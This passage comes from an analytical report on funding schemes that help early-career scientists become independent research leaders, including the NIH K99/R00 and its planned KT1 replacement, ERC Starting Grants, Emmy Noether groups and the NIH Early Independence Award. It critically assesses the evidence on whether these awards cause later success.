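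This concentration may reflect who applies or whom reviewers prefer. Woitowich and colleagues couldn't tell which, because the NIH doesn't publish data on unsuccessful applications. They do cite NIH figures for 2007 to 2017, released under a freedom of information request, which show success rates of 31.0% for White applicants, 26.7% for Asian applicants and 16.2% for Black applicants. Only 25 awards went to Black applicants in those years.

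Schmidt and colleagues, who had access to the cancer institute's applications, ranked institutions by the number of major grants each had won from the institute, with 1 as the highest rank. The median K99 holder had applied from an institution ranked 19th. The median rank was 21 for applicants whom reviewers discussed but the institute didn't fund, and 31.5 for those whom reviewers had ruled out before the discussion. A strong institution therefore seems to help mainly in getting applicants past the first cut, either because it attracts better postdocs and helps them write better applications or because reviewers trust its name.

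### The wait for a major grant

The R00 lasts three years, so its holder soon needs another grant to keep a research group running. Woitowich and colleagues measured the time from the start of the R00 to the first R01 or one of two comparable NIH grants. Men who had moved to one of the 25 best-funded institutions had the shortest median wait, 4.6 years, and an 84.6% chance of ever winning such a grant. Women who had stayed at a less well-funded institution waited a median of 7.4 years and had a 60% chance. Researchers who wait that long can reach their tenure review without a major grant and lose their jobs.

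Staying had the largest effect in the statistical model. Among awardees who had not yet won a major grant, those who stayed were about 29% less likely to win one at any given time than similar awardees who moved. Working outside the 25 best-funded institutions had the next largest effect, followed by being a woman.

Woitowich and colleagues say that each disadvantage adds about six months to the wait and lowers the chance of success by 5 to 6 percentage points. At that rate, three disadvantages would add about a year and a half and lower the chance by about 17 points. The actual gaps between people with none and people with all three are 2.8 years and 24.6 points, so adding up the separate effects understates how badly the most disadvantaged group fared.

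They suggest several reasons why staying might hurt. A university may offer a smaller start-up package to someone it already employs, or give them more committee work. Grant reviewers may also doubt that a person who still works near their old supervisor is independent. If these explanations are right, an independence fellowship should encourage its holders to move.

But selection could explain much of this pattern. The strongest candidates get several offers, so they are more likely to have an attractive one elsewhere. Others stay because of a partner's job or children, which may also affect how fast they can work. The model included no publication records or research fields, so it can't separate these explanations. It also classified institutions by their NIH funding in 2022, long after many award holders had started. An institution that happened to hire successful grant winners would have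 moved up the list because of them.

The funding level of the institution where awardees held their K99 made no difference to their later grants, but that of the institution that hired them did. This hints that a new PI's resources matter more than where they trained. However, reviewers may have held applicants from less famous institutions to a higher standard. The winners from those places would then have been unusually good, which could have hidden any advantage of training at a famous institution.

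### What the cancer institute learned from its own applicants

Schmidt and most of his co-authors work at the National Cancer Institute, so they were evaluating their own employer's programme. Working there also gave them access to reviewers' scores and rejected applications that outsiders can't see.

Reviewers scored each application on five criteria: the candidate, the career development plan, the research plan, the mentor and the institution. They also gave an overall score, which largely determined funding. The research plan score had the strongest correlation with the overall score, at 0.78, compared with 0.65 for the candidate, 0.55 for the mentor and 0.49 for the institution. Applications with a research plan score of 2 or better (1 is best and 9 is worst) fell within the usual funding range whatever their other scores, but even a perfect candidate score didn't guarantee that.

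This is an odd result for an award meant to develop people, though part of the explanation may be statistical. Reviewers rated nearly all candidates, mentors and institutions highly, so those ratings could do little to separate applicants. Schmidt and colleagues still suggest that reviewers give more weight to the candidate's overall potential. That would be an improvement only if ratings of the candidate predict later success better than ratings of the plan do, which the researchers didn't test.

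They then compared people who won a K99 between 2007 and 2017 with people who applied in those years but never won one from the institute. Reviewers had discussed some of the unsuccessful applications in full and set aside the others, typically the weaker half, after preliminary scoring. An "R01-type grant" here means an R01 or a grant the NIH treats as equivalent.

| Outcome by the end of 2022 | K99 holders | Discussed but unfunded | Not discussed |
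|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for an NIH research project grant as a PI | 89.8% | 55.9% | 47.7% |
| Won at least one R01-type grant | 65.6% | 32.4% | 18.6% |
| Years from PhD to first R01-type grant | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| R01-type grants within seven years of the first, including it | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Still at postdoc institution at first R01-type application | 25.1% | 36.9% | 41.1% |

K99 holders were twice as likely as discussed but unfunded applicants to win an R01-type grant. Roughly 60% to 75% of this gap, depending on how one splits it, exists because K99 holders were more likely to apply for a research project grant at all. Among those who did apply, about 73% of K99 holders and 58% of the unfunded applicants won an R01-type grant. Postdocs usually can't apply as principal investigators, so K99 holders differed from the others mainly in getting a post from which they could apply. That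 fits the design of the award, which pays the second phase only to people who get such a post.

However, this comparison makes the K99 look more effective than it is. Unsuccessful applicants can revise their application and try again, and 39.6% of the institute's K99s went to resubmissions. Many of the best applicants rejected the first time are therefore counted among the winners. The discussed but unfunded group contains only those who never won a K99, including some who gave up on an academic career after the first rejection.

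### More R01s, but not sooner

K99 holders took about ten years from the PhD to win their first R01-type grant, as long as applicants whose proposals were discussed in review but not funded. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the award doesn't speed up the move to independence, which was one of its original purposes.

This conclusion goes further than the figures allow, because the average covers only people who won a grant. Suppose that without the award, some holders would have won an R01 after ten years and the others never would have. If, with the award, the first group wins after nine years and half as many people from the second group win after twelve, the average is still ten years, even though the award helped both groups.

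The Markey Scholars showed the reverse pattern, with faster first R01s but no more grants than the best unsuccessful candidates. Part of the difference may arise because the Markey evaluation measured time from the first faculty post, while Schmidt and colleagues measured it from the doctorate. The Markey award could also keep few extra people in academia, because most rejected candidates stayed anyway. K99 applicants had less certain prospects, so an award could do more to change who became a PI. A longer R00 phase might also make applying for an R01 less urgent, because the holder already has a grant of nearly the same size.

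Schmidt and colleagues mention an early, unpublished analysis which found that the time to an R01 fell by about a year after the NIH cut the limit on postdoctoral experience from five years to four in 2014. The change may have helped researchers get R01s sooner, but excluding people with five years of experience would shorten the average even if nobody's career went any faster.

### Can a postdoc do without it?

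Data from the cancer institute suggest that postdocs don't need a K99 to get a faculty job, though some worry that universities now require one. Among the early-career investigators who won an R01-type grant from the institute in 2020 and 2021, 14.8% had held a K99, and 31% had held any NIH career development award (the K series, which includes the K99). More than half of the K99 applicants whom reviewers discussed but the institute didn't fund later applied for NIH research grants as PIs.

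The award can still help people who don't strictly need it. Of 193 former holders who answered a survey, 95% said it had helped them compete for an independent post. In interviews, some described more invitations and offers from their preferred institutions. The institutions where K99 holders made their first R01-type application had a median rank of 36.5, compared with 41 for discussed but unfunded applicants. The difference is small, and the holders had started from slightly stronger institutions.

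### Did the award cause any of this?

Neither Woitowich and colleagues nor Schmidt and colleagues estimated the effect of the award itself. Woitowich and colleagues had no unsuccessful applicants to compare with the winners. One of their reviewers noted that the NIH had not released the data needed for such a comparison, which others had made for an early-career grant in the Netherlands. Schmidt and colleagues had data on unsuccessful applicants, but compared whole groups without adjusting for differences in how promising the applicants were.

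The closest evidence comes from other NIH K awards. Nikaj and Lund (2019) compared funded and unfunded applicants for these awards, and Woitowich and colleagues cite them for the finding that holding a K award tends to increase a researcher's later funding success. This makes it more plausible that the K99 has some effect, but doesn't show how large the effect is. The main other K awards pay for supervised research time and lack the K99's most distinctive feature, the R00 money that a holder can take to a new employer. The K99 also attracts people who expect to get a faculty post within about two years, so its applicants probably differ from those for awards meant to give longer supervision.

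The NIH is unusually well placed to find out more, because it has a score for every application that reviewers discussed and has made more than 3,400 awards to researchers outside its own laboratories. If one winner in five scored close to the funding line, there would be nearly 700 winners to compare with applicants who just missed. That is probably enough for a regression discontinuity analysis across the NIH, although not within a single institute.

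Such a study would have to account for the fact that institutes don't always follow the scores exactly, and that applicants who narrowly miss often win on a second attempt. Analysts could handle resubmission by comparing applicants by their first score, whether or not they won later. This would show the effect of narrowly winning the first time, which is smaller than the effect of getting the award rather than never getting it.

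### The replacement: KT1/R00

In August 2026, the NIH (2026) announced that it would replace the K99 with a new award, the KT1/R00, for applications due on or after October 12, 2027. The KT1 will also absorb the older K22 transition awards. The NIH describes the change as part of a wider effort to offer fewer career awards and cut paperwork.

The basic design will stay the same. NIH's *Mentored Career Transition Award (KT1/R00)* (2026), a forecast of the funding announcement, describes one or two supervised years, then up to three independent years. To enter the second phase, awardees will still need to make satisfactory progress and have a tenure-track or equivalent post. NIH expects to make the first awards in July 2028.

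Reviewers will score three areas instead of five: the candidate and career development plan, the mentor and institution, and the research plan. The NIH describes K awards as career development awards rather than research grants, which is close to what Schmidt and colleagues had argued. But merging the criteria doesn't determine how much weight reviewers give each one, and the same applicants will win if reviewers still base their overall judgment mainly on the research plan.

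Applicants will no longer need a plan for managing and sharing data. The NIH will also stop offering K awards for people who want to lead their own clinical trials. Holders may gain experience in a mentor's trial, but they can't use K funds to run a trial.

The change could matter most to cancer researchers with long postdocs. Schmidt and colleagues had recommended raising the limit on postdoctoral experience to six years, and the National Cancer Institute did so in late 2024, according to OncoDaily's *NCI has issued a funding opportunity for the Pathway to Independence Award* (2024). The institute's *The NCI K99/R00* directs applicants to the institute's own announcements instead of the NIH-wide ones. All current K99 announcements will expire by July 13, 2027, and the NIH describes the KT1 as having a four-year limit. Unless the institute issues a new exception, cancer postdocs in their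 fifth and sixth years will lose eligibility.

The NIH has not yet published the size or number of the new awards, so applicants can't tell whether the $249,000 cap on the independent phase will change.

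## ERC Starting Grants: money to build a first research team

The European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007, funds basic research in every field. Its Starting Grants pay up to €1.5 million over at most five years. Researchers receive them at about the stage when a K99/R00 holder enters the second phase of that award, but Starting Grants are larger and last longer. Grantees can use the money to hire a first team, so they should get more practice in directing other people than holders of the American bridging awards do.

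### Who can apply, and what the money buys

Applicants can come from any country, but they must do the research in the EU or in a country associated with its research programme, such as the UK or Switzerland. CORDIS's *ERC Starting Grants*, a page on the EU's research database, describes the grant as support for people who are starting their own team or have recently started one. Applicants should already show some potential for independence, for example by having published an important paper as main author or a paper without their doctoral supervisor.

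Some ERC grantees already lead a small group when they apply, so the grant can't have made them independent, though it may let them lead more people. The NIH's K99, by contrast, is only for people who still need supervision.

ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* reports that researchers used to apply between two and seven years after their doctorate. For the 2027 call, the ERC extended the limit to ten years, with extra time for parental leave or clinical training (ERC, 2026). It also removed the minimum wait, so applicants only need to have defended their thesis by the deadline (Latvian Council of Science slides). Nobody can win more than one Starting Grant.

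The ERC chose the wider eligibility window because researchers become independent at different stages in different countries and fields. But it makes recent PhD graduates compete with people who have had a decade to build a record. Unless panels adjust for career stage, more of the money may go to people who already lead a group.

Grantees spend much of the money on staff, mainly doctoral students and postdocs. They can request more than €1.5 million if they need major equipment, large research facilities or costly fieldwork. People who move to Europe can request up to €2 million to set up a laboratory or team (ERC, 2026). These extras explain why the 421 grants in the 2026 call averaged nearly €1.7 million.

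The ERC estimates that those 421 grants will create more than 2,700 jobs, or between six and seven per grantee. If every job lasted the full five years, the entire budget would cover about €52,000 a year for each, with nothing left for equipment, overheads or the grantee's own salary. So many of the jobs are probably shorter than that, and a typical team probably has fewer than six people at any one time.

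### Two rounds of review

The proposal has five pages on the idea and seven on the method, according to *ERC publishes Work Programme 2027* from EU-Büro, a German advice office for EU research funding. In the first round, a panel reads the five-page part together with the applicant's CV and track record, according to University of Macedonia's *ERC Work Programme*. For applicants who pass, outside specialists also review the project in a second round, and the panel ranks the finalists.

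Panels judge the project and the researcher on excellence alone. Unlike K99 reviewers, they don't score the mentor or institution separately, although a famous laboratory can still improve an applicant's CV.

The ERC fixes a budget for each broad domain, then divides it among the domain's panels in proportion to the money their applicants request. This keeps success rates similar across panels. Success rates are also similar across domains, with figures from ERC (2026) implying 9.0% in the life sciences, 8.6% in the physical sciences and engineering, and 8.8% in the social sciences and humanities. A field can therefore gain grants by producing more applicants, whether or not the ERC thinks it needs more research leads.

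### Why the odds have fallen

The ERC funded 8.8% of the 4,807 proposals submitted to its 2026 call. EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026* puts the success rate for the previous call at 12.2%. The 2027 call attracted 7,710 proposals, 60% more than in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. The budget fell from €705 million to €594 million, which is enough for about 373 grants, or fewer than one for every 20 proposals.

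That forecast may prove too low. The Brussels Times' *EU triples research funding to €1.85b as global scientists flock to EU* reports that in December 2026 the European Commission announced another €700 million for the ERC, some of it for early-career grants. To fund 8.8% of applicants again, the ERC would need about 300 more Starting Grants than it had planned, costing roughly €480 million, and the €700 million also has to cover other schemes.

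The longer window probably explains part of the jump in applications, since it doubled the number of years in which people can apply. Mari Moora, a vice-rector at the University of Tartu who has sat on an ERC panel, thinks AI is another cause. She told ERR News that many of the proposals she had recently reviewed were dull and unoriginal, and that AI may have largely written them. She thinks a good idea in a well-written proposal has about the same chance as before. This is one reviewer's impression, but if she is right, the success rate exaggerates how much harder the competition has become.

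### Applicants on either side of the funding line

Sixteen ERC grantees have won Nobel Prizes, according to The Brussels Times. The ERC's supporters often cite its grantees' prizes, but selection alone could explain much of that record.

Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, tried to separate the effect of winning from existing differences between winners and other applicants. They studied people who applied between 2007 and 2013 and reached the second round, about 30% of all applicants. About half of these finalists won.

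The final sample has 3,521 applicants for Starting Grants, of whom 2,117 won, and 3,256 applicants for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers. Ghirelli and colleagues followed the applicants' publications for up to nine years after the application, which matters because a Starting Grant can last five years and the resulting papers take time to appear.

They first used regression discontinuity. Each panel had its own ranking and funding line every year, so they lined up all the rankings at the last funded applicant and compared people a few places above and below. Within five places of the line, for example, the Starting Grant sample has 678 near-winners and 506 near-misses. Officials followed the rankings strictly, so discretion doesn't undermine the design as it does in some other schemes.

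Researchers who narrowly won a grant did not do significantly better in any year than those who narrowly missed one, for either type of grant. Ghirelli and colleagues looked at total papers, papers in the top 1% and top 10% of journals, citations relative to similar papers, and the h-index, which is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

Ghirelli and colleagues removed 720 rejected applicants from the comparison group because they won an ERC grant on a later attempt. These people were probably among the strongest near-misses, so removing them should have made the grants look better than they are. The evaluation of the K99 at the National Cancer Institute had the same problem. The bias makes the lack of a visible benefit in the ERC result more convincing, because applicants who narrowly won did not outperform even a weakened comparison group.

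However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that the grant had no effect. For Starting Grants, the estimated gap in total papers between near-winners and near-misses had a standard error of 2.3 papers before the application, when the two groups should have had equal records. Totals nine years later probably vary even more between people, so the method could easily miss a gain of four or five papers.

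Physics was the only exception among the fields. Near-winners of Starting Grants in physics published more papers and had a higher h-index than near-misses, but near-winners of Advanced Grants in physics did not. Ghirelli and colleagues tested five measures in 11 fields for two types of grant, a total of 110 combinations. At the usual 5% significance level, five or six would look significant by chance even if no grant had any effect. Physics is also not among the fields where their other method found higher output, so the exception may well be due to chance.

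### More EU money, but more money overall?

Winning a grant seemed to bring more EU funding. Ghirelli and colleagues counted the funds acknowledged in applicants' papers and found that applicants who narrowly won either type of grant acknowledged more EU funds than those who narrowly missed out. Among Starting Grant applicants, this difference appeared in mathematics, physics and two groups of social-science panels. Part of the difference is automatic, because the ERC grant itself counts as an EU fund. Ghirelli and colleagues interpret the result as a Matthew effect, in which past success attracts further funding.

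They found no significant difference in the total number of funds from all sources, and suggest that rejected applicants made up for the missing EU money with national, regional or university grants. This is plausible because some national funders help people who narrowly miss an ERC grant. The Estonian Research Council, for example, is considering expanding its support for them, according to ERR News.

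But another explanation is that the total is much harder to estimate than the EU count. In the Starting Grant data from before the application, the standard error was about 0.9 funds for the total and 0.1 for EU funds. One extra EU grant would be easy to detect in the EU count but could be undetectable in the total, even if rejected applicants had replaced none of the money.

The counts also include co-authors' funds and don't reflect the size of each grant, so a small university grant counts as much as another €1.5 million from the ERC. The study therefore can't show whether near-winners and near-misses had similar amounts to spend.

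### Gains among the highest-ranked winners

Ghirelli and colleagues used difference-in-differences to include people ranked far above the funding line. They compared all winners with the higher-ranked half of the rejected finalists and adjusted for how much each person had published before applying.

By the ninth year, Starting Grant winners had gained significantly more papers in the top 1% of journals and a higher h-index. Advanced Grant winners had gained in total papers and in papers in the top 10% of journals. Significant gains in output usually took at least seven years to appear. Both groups also gained EU funds within about three years, but neither gained significantly in the total number of funds.

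Output rose mainly in chemistry, medicine, the earth and space sciences, and two groups of panels covering human behaviour and the mind. Chemists with Starting Grants gained the most, and their total number of funds also rose. Ghirelli and colleagues suggest that the grant helps most where research is expensive. They may be right, but physics and engineering can be just as expensive, and they don't single out either field.

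The results differed by the winners' rank. For both Starting and Advanced Grants, lower-ranked winners gained EU funds but showed no significant increase in output or citations. Higher-ranked winners published more papers, placed more of them in top journals and had a higher h-index. The higher-ranked winners therefore seem to account for the average gain.

This fits the result at the funding line. Suppose a panel funds ten people, and the grant brings six extra papers to each of the top five and none to the others. The average winner gains three papers, which difference-in-differences would detect. Comparing the tenth-ranked applicant with the eleventh would correctly show no gain for people near the line.

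### Did the panels simply predict who would succeed?

The top-ranked winners may have had better ideas, so that extra money and staff helped them more. But they probably had the best chances of getting money elsewhere, which should have made the ERC grant matter less to them.

Panels may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do well. That would break the parallel-trends assumption, and the difference-in-differences estimate would include success that the grant didn't cause.

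Ghirelli and colleagues checked this assumption over the five years before the application. In their main comparison, after they adjusted for earlier publications, trends looked parallel for every outcome but one. When they included the lower-ranked losers, the assumption held less well for some outcomes. They conclude that the grant caused the gain among top-ranked winners, because the two groups' trends did not differ beforehand.

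That conclusion is too strong, especially for Starting Grants. Many of these applicants had been publishing for only a few years, and researchers often publish far more once they run a group. Suppose top-ranked applicants always publish 10% more than the rejected finalists. Early on, that means 2.2 papers a year instead of 2, which adds up to one extra paper over five years. Later it means 6.6 instead of 6, or more than five extra papers over nine years. The early difference would be easy to miss, so the later one would look like an effect of the grant.

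Adjusting for earlier publications makes this less likely, but it can't capture promise that panels saw only in the proposals.

The lack of gains among lower-ranked winners doesn't settle the matter either. It suggests that the method doesn't produce false gains for winners near the funding cutoff, but their prospects were also the most similar to those of the rejected finalists.

Comparing higher-ranked with lower-ranked rejected applicants would help, because neither group had the grant. If the higher-ranked ones also pulled ahead in later years, the panels were probably predicting success. If they didn't, there would be a stronger case that the grant itself helped the top winners. For now, the result near the funding line is easier to trust, although it is imprecise and applies only to borderline applicants.

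The finding may also apply less well to future applicants. About 15% of applicants won in the years that Ghirelli and colleagues studied. With a success rate near 5%, applicants near today's cutoff might resemble the higher-ranked winners of that period. But the ERC plans 373 grants for 2027, close to the roughly 350 Starting Grant winners per call in their sample. If most of the additional applicants are weak, as Moora suspects, applicants near the cutoff are still much like those in the study.

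Ghirelli and colleagues suggest that expensive peer review may be hard to justify for choosing among borderline applicants, and point to funders that are trying partial lotteries. The case for a lottery requires only that panels can't tell which borderline applicants would benefit most, so it can hold even if the grant has an effect.

### What a team changes

Paper counts are an awkward way to judge a grant that pays for staff. In many laboratory sciences, the head of a group is an author on most of its papers, so hiring several people should raise the grantee's count even if the grantee becomes no better at research or leadership. This makes the lack of a clear gain near the funding line more surprising. Applicants who narrowly missed the grant may have built similar teams with other money, or the estimates may have been too noisy to show a difference.

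Ghirelli and colleagues review some evidence on this from national grants. Langfeldt and colleagues (2015) found that research grants raised the number of papers in Norway but not in Denmark, and attributed the Norwegian gain to grant holders adding staff. Carayol and Lanoë (2017) found that French project grants raised publications by 3.5% and clearly increased the number of co-authors. They couldn't tell from their data whether the winners had hired more junior researchers, and so were directing more people, or had become more attractive to outside collaborators.

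Grants seem to do more where researchers have few alternatives. Ganguli (2017) studied a grant for scientists in the former Soviet Union when other funding had collapsed. The grant led to about two extra publications per scientist in three years and made them more likely to stay in science. Benavente and colleagues (2012) also found about two extra papers from a Chilean grant that was almost the only national source of research money, though the papers' average citations didn't rise. In Argentina, Chudnovsky and colleagues (2008) found a gain of about one paper over five years, with a larger effect for younger scientists.

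These results support the idea that borderline ERC applicants gain little because they can find money elsewhere, but don't prove it, because the schemes also differed in size, period and the kind of scientist they funded.

Promotion is a closer measure of leadership than publication. Baruffaldi and colleagues (2020) used regression discontinuity to study a Swiss grant that paid researchers to work abroad, and found no significant effect on career progress or the number of papers. That grant paid for mobility rather than a team, so the result is weak evidence on whether an ERC grantee's staff budget helps with promotion.

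Leadership also involves choosing an agenda that others wouldn't. The ERC says it wants ambitious research, but Ghirelli and colleagues found no credible way to measure groundbreaking or high-risk work in their data. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) uses the novelty of researchers' publications as a proxy for risk. It examines whether the ERC selects people with a record of risky research, and compares winners with a random sample of unsuccessful applicants.

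A panel might reject applicants with unusual records, but its grants might still free the winners to try something unusual. An evaluator therefore has to study selection and the effect of the award separately, by comparing how novel applicants' work was before the decision and then how much its novelty changed afterwards. Novelty is also only a rough proxy for risk, because an unusual combination of ideas can be safe to test and a conventional experiment can be very likely to fail.

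Ghirelli and colleagues' outcomes also leave out group size, promotion and what happened to each group's members. Two grantees with the same number of papers would look equally successful, even if one had trained five future PIs and the other's students had all abandoned their doctorates. An evaluator could measure leadership more directly by comparing how many people near-winners and near-misses supervised, how many of those people finished their training, and how many went on to lead research. The last comparison would need care, because a prestigious grant may attract stronger students as well as pay for more of them.

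## Junior group leader posts: independence from the first day

An ERC Starting Grant pays for a team, but the grantee still needs a host institution that will employ them. A junior group leader post provides both the job and the team. The holder runs a small group from the first day, usually for five to eight years, and chooses what it works on. Most of these posts don't guarantee a permanent job afterwards.

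Supporters say people learn to lead a group by leading one. Critics say that a fixed-term group leaves its leader stranded at around 40 if no permanent post turns up. Evaluations of a German scheme and an American one provide evidence on both claims.

### Emmy Noether groups

The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of academic research, started the Emmy Noether Programme in 1999. German academics had traditionally worked under a professor while completing a habilitation, a second qualification after the doctorate that opened the way to a professorship. The DFG wanted to offer another route, in which researchers would run a group to show that they could do a professor's job.

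Applicants need two to four years of postdoctoral experience, an excellent project and substantial international research experience, according to DFG (2026). They can't already hold similar funding for a junior group. According to DFG's *Emmy Noether Programme*, applicants can expect a decision in about eight months.

The Emmy Noether award pays for the leader's own post, other staff and project costs (Research in Germany, *Emmy Noether Programme*). It lasts six years, but the DFG commits money for only the first three at the start (DFG, 2021). The leader must pass an evaluation at the end of the third year to get the rest. The award is meant to make its holder eligible for a professorship, but holders have to find one themselves.

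### What became of the German group leaders

*Career Paths in the Emmy Noether Programme and the Heisenberg Fellowship* (Heidler, 2016) followed everyone whose application the DFG decided in 2007 or 2008. The DFG funded 139 of the 333 applicants, or 42%, about twice the success rate for the K99 at the National Cancer Institute. Heidler worked from CVs rather than a survey and found current ones for 98% of the people in his study, so he largely avoided the missing-data problem that weakened the Markey evaluation.

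| Position in 2015 | Funded | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Professor or equivalent | 62.6% | 28.9% |
| Independent researcher below that level | 33.8% | 45.4% |
| Researcher without much independence | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Outside academic research | 2.9% | 15.5% |

"Professor or equivalent" includes associate professors abroad and department heads at research institutes, so it is a broader measure of leadership than holding a German university chair. But someone who leads a team at a company and no longer publishes counts as having left research.

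Heidler, who worked for the DFG, concludes that the programme is highly effective at helping its holders succeed. His comparison can't show that, because he didn't adjust for differences between the funded and rejected applicants. If the award had no effect, 143 of the 333 applicants would have become professors anyway, and the reviewers would have funded 87 of those 143 (61%) but only 52 of the other 190 (27%). That would take a good deal of foresight, but the reviewers had read the applicants' proposals and publications, so selection could explain much of the gap.

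A larger study by Heidler, Reinhardt and colleagues (2017), in *Forschungsförderung und Karrierewege*, statistically adjusted for recorded traits. It had no data on applicants' scientific performance or the quality of their proposals, the things reviewers cared about most.

DFG's *Staying in Research* (2023) concludes more cautiously that selection and funding probably both play a part. It used the DFG's own database to check the academic titles of people who had applied between 2007 and 2011, 11 to 15 years later. By then, 73% of funded applicants and 38% of rejected ones were professors, including junior professors.

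The database exaggerates this gap. The DFG updates a person's title only when it has contact with them, and an earlier check against CVs found that the database under-reported the status of rejected applicants by about 20%. If it misses one in five of their professorships, the true figure for rejected applicants is about 47%, and the gap shrinks from 35 points to 26. Rejected applicants were also more likely to go abroad, where the DFG easily loses track of them. Heidler and colleagues found 22% of them at foreign research institutions, compared with 12% of funded applicants.

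Heidler's data suggested that the award mattered more for women. Among rejected applicants, 19% of women and 32% of men had become professors, while funded women and men did almost equally well. He took this to support the idea that women find it harder to recover from a setback. But the 19% is only nine of 47 women. In the DFG's larger, later data, funded applicants' lead over rejected ones was nearly the same for women (37 points) and men (35 points).

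### Skipping the postdoc

The NIH's Early Independence Award, which began in 2011, gives people a group even sooner. It is for scientists who want to skip the postdoc and start their own research soon after a doctorate or clinical training. For awards that start in 2027, applicants must finish that training between May 2025 and September 2027, according to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Applicants must still be working under someone else when they apply. They count as non-independent only if a mentor has to approve the direction of their research, a condition that the K99's signs of independence don't include.

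The NIH expects to make about ten awards a year, and it funded 20% of applications between 2021 and 2025. Each institution can submit only two, so many candidates must first win an internal competition, as the Markey nominees did. Reviewers focus on the candidate and the host institution's commitments. They don't ask for preliminary data, which removes an obstacle for people who have never had their own laboratory.

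The award has paid $250,000 a year in direct costs for up to five years. Direct costs exclude the host's overheads, so the award is considerably more generous than the second phase of the K99, whose similar yearly cap includes overheads. Holders must spend at least 80% of their time on research. They need a host that will give them an independent post from the start, with space and support staff, but NIH's *Application Process* says the post "need not be permanent or tenure-track". They can move the award to another American institution.

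### Did they need the extra training?

The NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the US government, to evaluate the award. In *Evaluation of the NIH Early Independence Award Initiative*, Tinkle, Han and colleagues (2020) compared the first 39 holders with 117 scientists who won their first R01 in the same years, matched on field and on the length and size of the award. The holders who answered a survey had less than two years of research experience after their training when they won, while those in the comparison group had between three and 12.

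Everyone in the comparison group had already won an R01, so the group excludes anyone who did a long postdoc and then failed to become a PI. The study can therefore show whether the award holders, who skipped the postdoc, kept up with people who took the usual path and succeeded, but not whether they did better than they would have without the award.

The award holders kept up with the R01 group. On papers where they were first or last author, their citation rate relative to similar papers averaged 3.34, compared with 2.20 for the R01 holders. Roughly half of each group later won another NIH research or career development award.

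Tinkle and colleagues also report that 44% of holders won a later R01, compared with 43% of the comparison group. This was a first R01 for the holders and a second for the others, though Tinkle and colleagues treat the results as equal success. More than half of the holders still had no R01 seven to nine years after the award. At the National Cancer Institute, about two-thirds of K99 holders eventually won an R01 or its equivalent.

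The holders who did win one took an average of 4.5 years from the start of the award, which puts most of them within about six years of finishing their training. K99 holders at the cancer institute took about ten years from the PhD. Some of this difference arises because the study ended before slower holders could win, and because some holders were physicians, whose time was counted from the end of clinical training. Even so, a gap of about four years suggests that many postdocs at this level could run their own projects earlier than they do.

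That may apply only to very unusual people. The NIH chose a handful of applicants a year, and their own institutions had already singled them out. Tinkle and colleagues raise the possibility that more doctoral students could manage with similar training, but their study didn't test it.

### Groups inside research institutes

Research institutes outside universities also host junior group leaders. The Max Planck Society, which runs a large network of publicly funded institutes in Germany, appoints leaders of Max Planck Research Groups through international competition. A leader gets a salary, staff and a running budget at one of the institutes, typically for five or six years with a possible extension. The institute also supplies laboratories and administration. Its permanent leadership posts are mostly directorships, which few group leaders can expect to get, so most have to look for a permanent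 post elsewhere.

The Whitehead Institute, an independent biomedical institute affiliated with MIT, has run a smaller version since the 1980s. It gives a few young scientists a laboratory soon after their doctorate or medical training, pays for staff, lets them use the institute's equipment and doesn't require them to teach. Whitehead Fellows normally leave for a faculty post after a few years. Early fellows included David Page, who later directed the institute, and Eric Lander, who became the founding director of the Broad Institute, a large genomics centre.

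Selection alone could explain such names, but the design is probably the closest model for employers that can't offer professorships, including most AI safety organisations. The Whitehead needs spare space, shared equipment and senior scientists nearby, but it doesn't have to create a permanent job for each fellow. It can also draw on MIT for students.

The pool of candidates for such posts appears to be small. Tinkle and colleagues wanted to compare holders of the NIH Early Independence Award with people who had won private fellowships for exceptional young life scientists. They found 17 people with a five-year private award of similar size from the same years, but 14 of them had also won the Early Independence Award. Those 14 made up more than a third of all its holders, and the other three were too few for a comparison.

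Different committees may have recognised the same talented people. The first award may also have made the second easier to win, or hosts may have asked their fellows to apply to the NIH to help cover costs. Whatever the reason, a new funder that looks for the same signs of promise may end up paying people who already have a group.

### Does running a group teach leadership?

Tinkle and colleagues asked both groups how ready they had been when they applied. Among the Early Independence Award holders, 88% said their scientific thinking had been mature enough to shape a research programme, as did 87% of the R01 group. But only 48% of the holders had felt prepared to manage technical staff, compared with 77% of the R01 group.

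These figures come from 25 award holders and 39 others, who were recalling how they felt seven to nine years earlier. The survey could reliably detect only large differences. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that the extra years did little for people's ability to choose research questions and more for their ability to direct others. Many in the R01 group had held faculty or staff scientist jobs before the grant, so they may have learned to manage people in those jobs rather than as postdocs.

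The holders' inexperience didn't visibly slow them down. Both groups took a similar time to publish a first paper from the award, and just under half of each said they had taken on more staff in the first two years. This is some evidence that people can learn to manage on the job.

Some holders wanted more help. One wrote that the award emphasised independence while "failing to recognize the critical need for mentorship". This person needed no help with research questions but took several years to find advice on setting up a group and supervising people. Half of the ten holders who described a difficult transition blamed their institution for problems such as too little space or pressure from senior faculty. The NIH now says that hosts should give holders the same mentoring that assistant professors get.

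A natural test of the Emmy Noether groups is to compare them with the Heisenberg Fellowship, a DFG award that doesn't depend on learning to lead. It supports people who already qualify for a professorship while they wait for a suitable vacancy. In Heidler's data, 83% of funded Heisenberg applicants and 54% of rejected ones were professors or equivalent by 2015. That gap of about 30 points is almost as large as the 34-point gap for Emmy Noether.

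Heisenberg fellows also got their professorships quickly, mostly within one to three years of the decision. Heidler and colleagues think the fellowship signals quality, which seems right, since fellows had little time to become better scientists. If recognition and selection can produce a 30-point gap among people who were already qualified, they could also produce much of the Emmy Noether gap. The Emmy Noether results therefore don't prove that practice in running a group got people their professorships.

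Universities also seem to have been slow to accept a junior group as proof of leadership. Heidler cites a 2008 evaluation in which 47% of Emmy Noether holders had completed a habilitation, although the programme was designed to make one unnecessary. Many thought a habilitation would improve their chances of a professorship, and at some universities it made the right to award doctorates easier to get. The share had fallen to about 30% among those who won funding in 2007 and 2008. It was 40% among holders who had become professors, and two-thirds in the humanities and social sciences.

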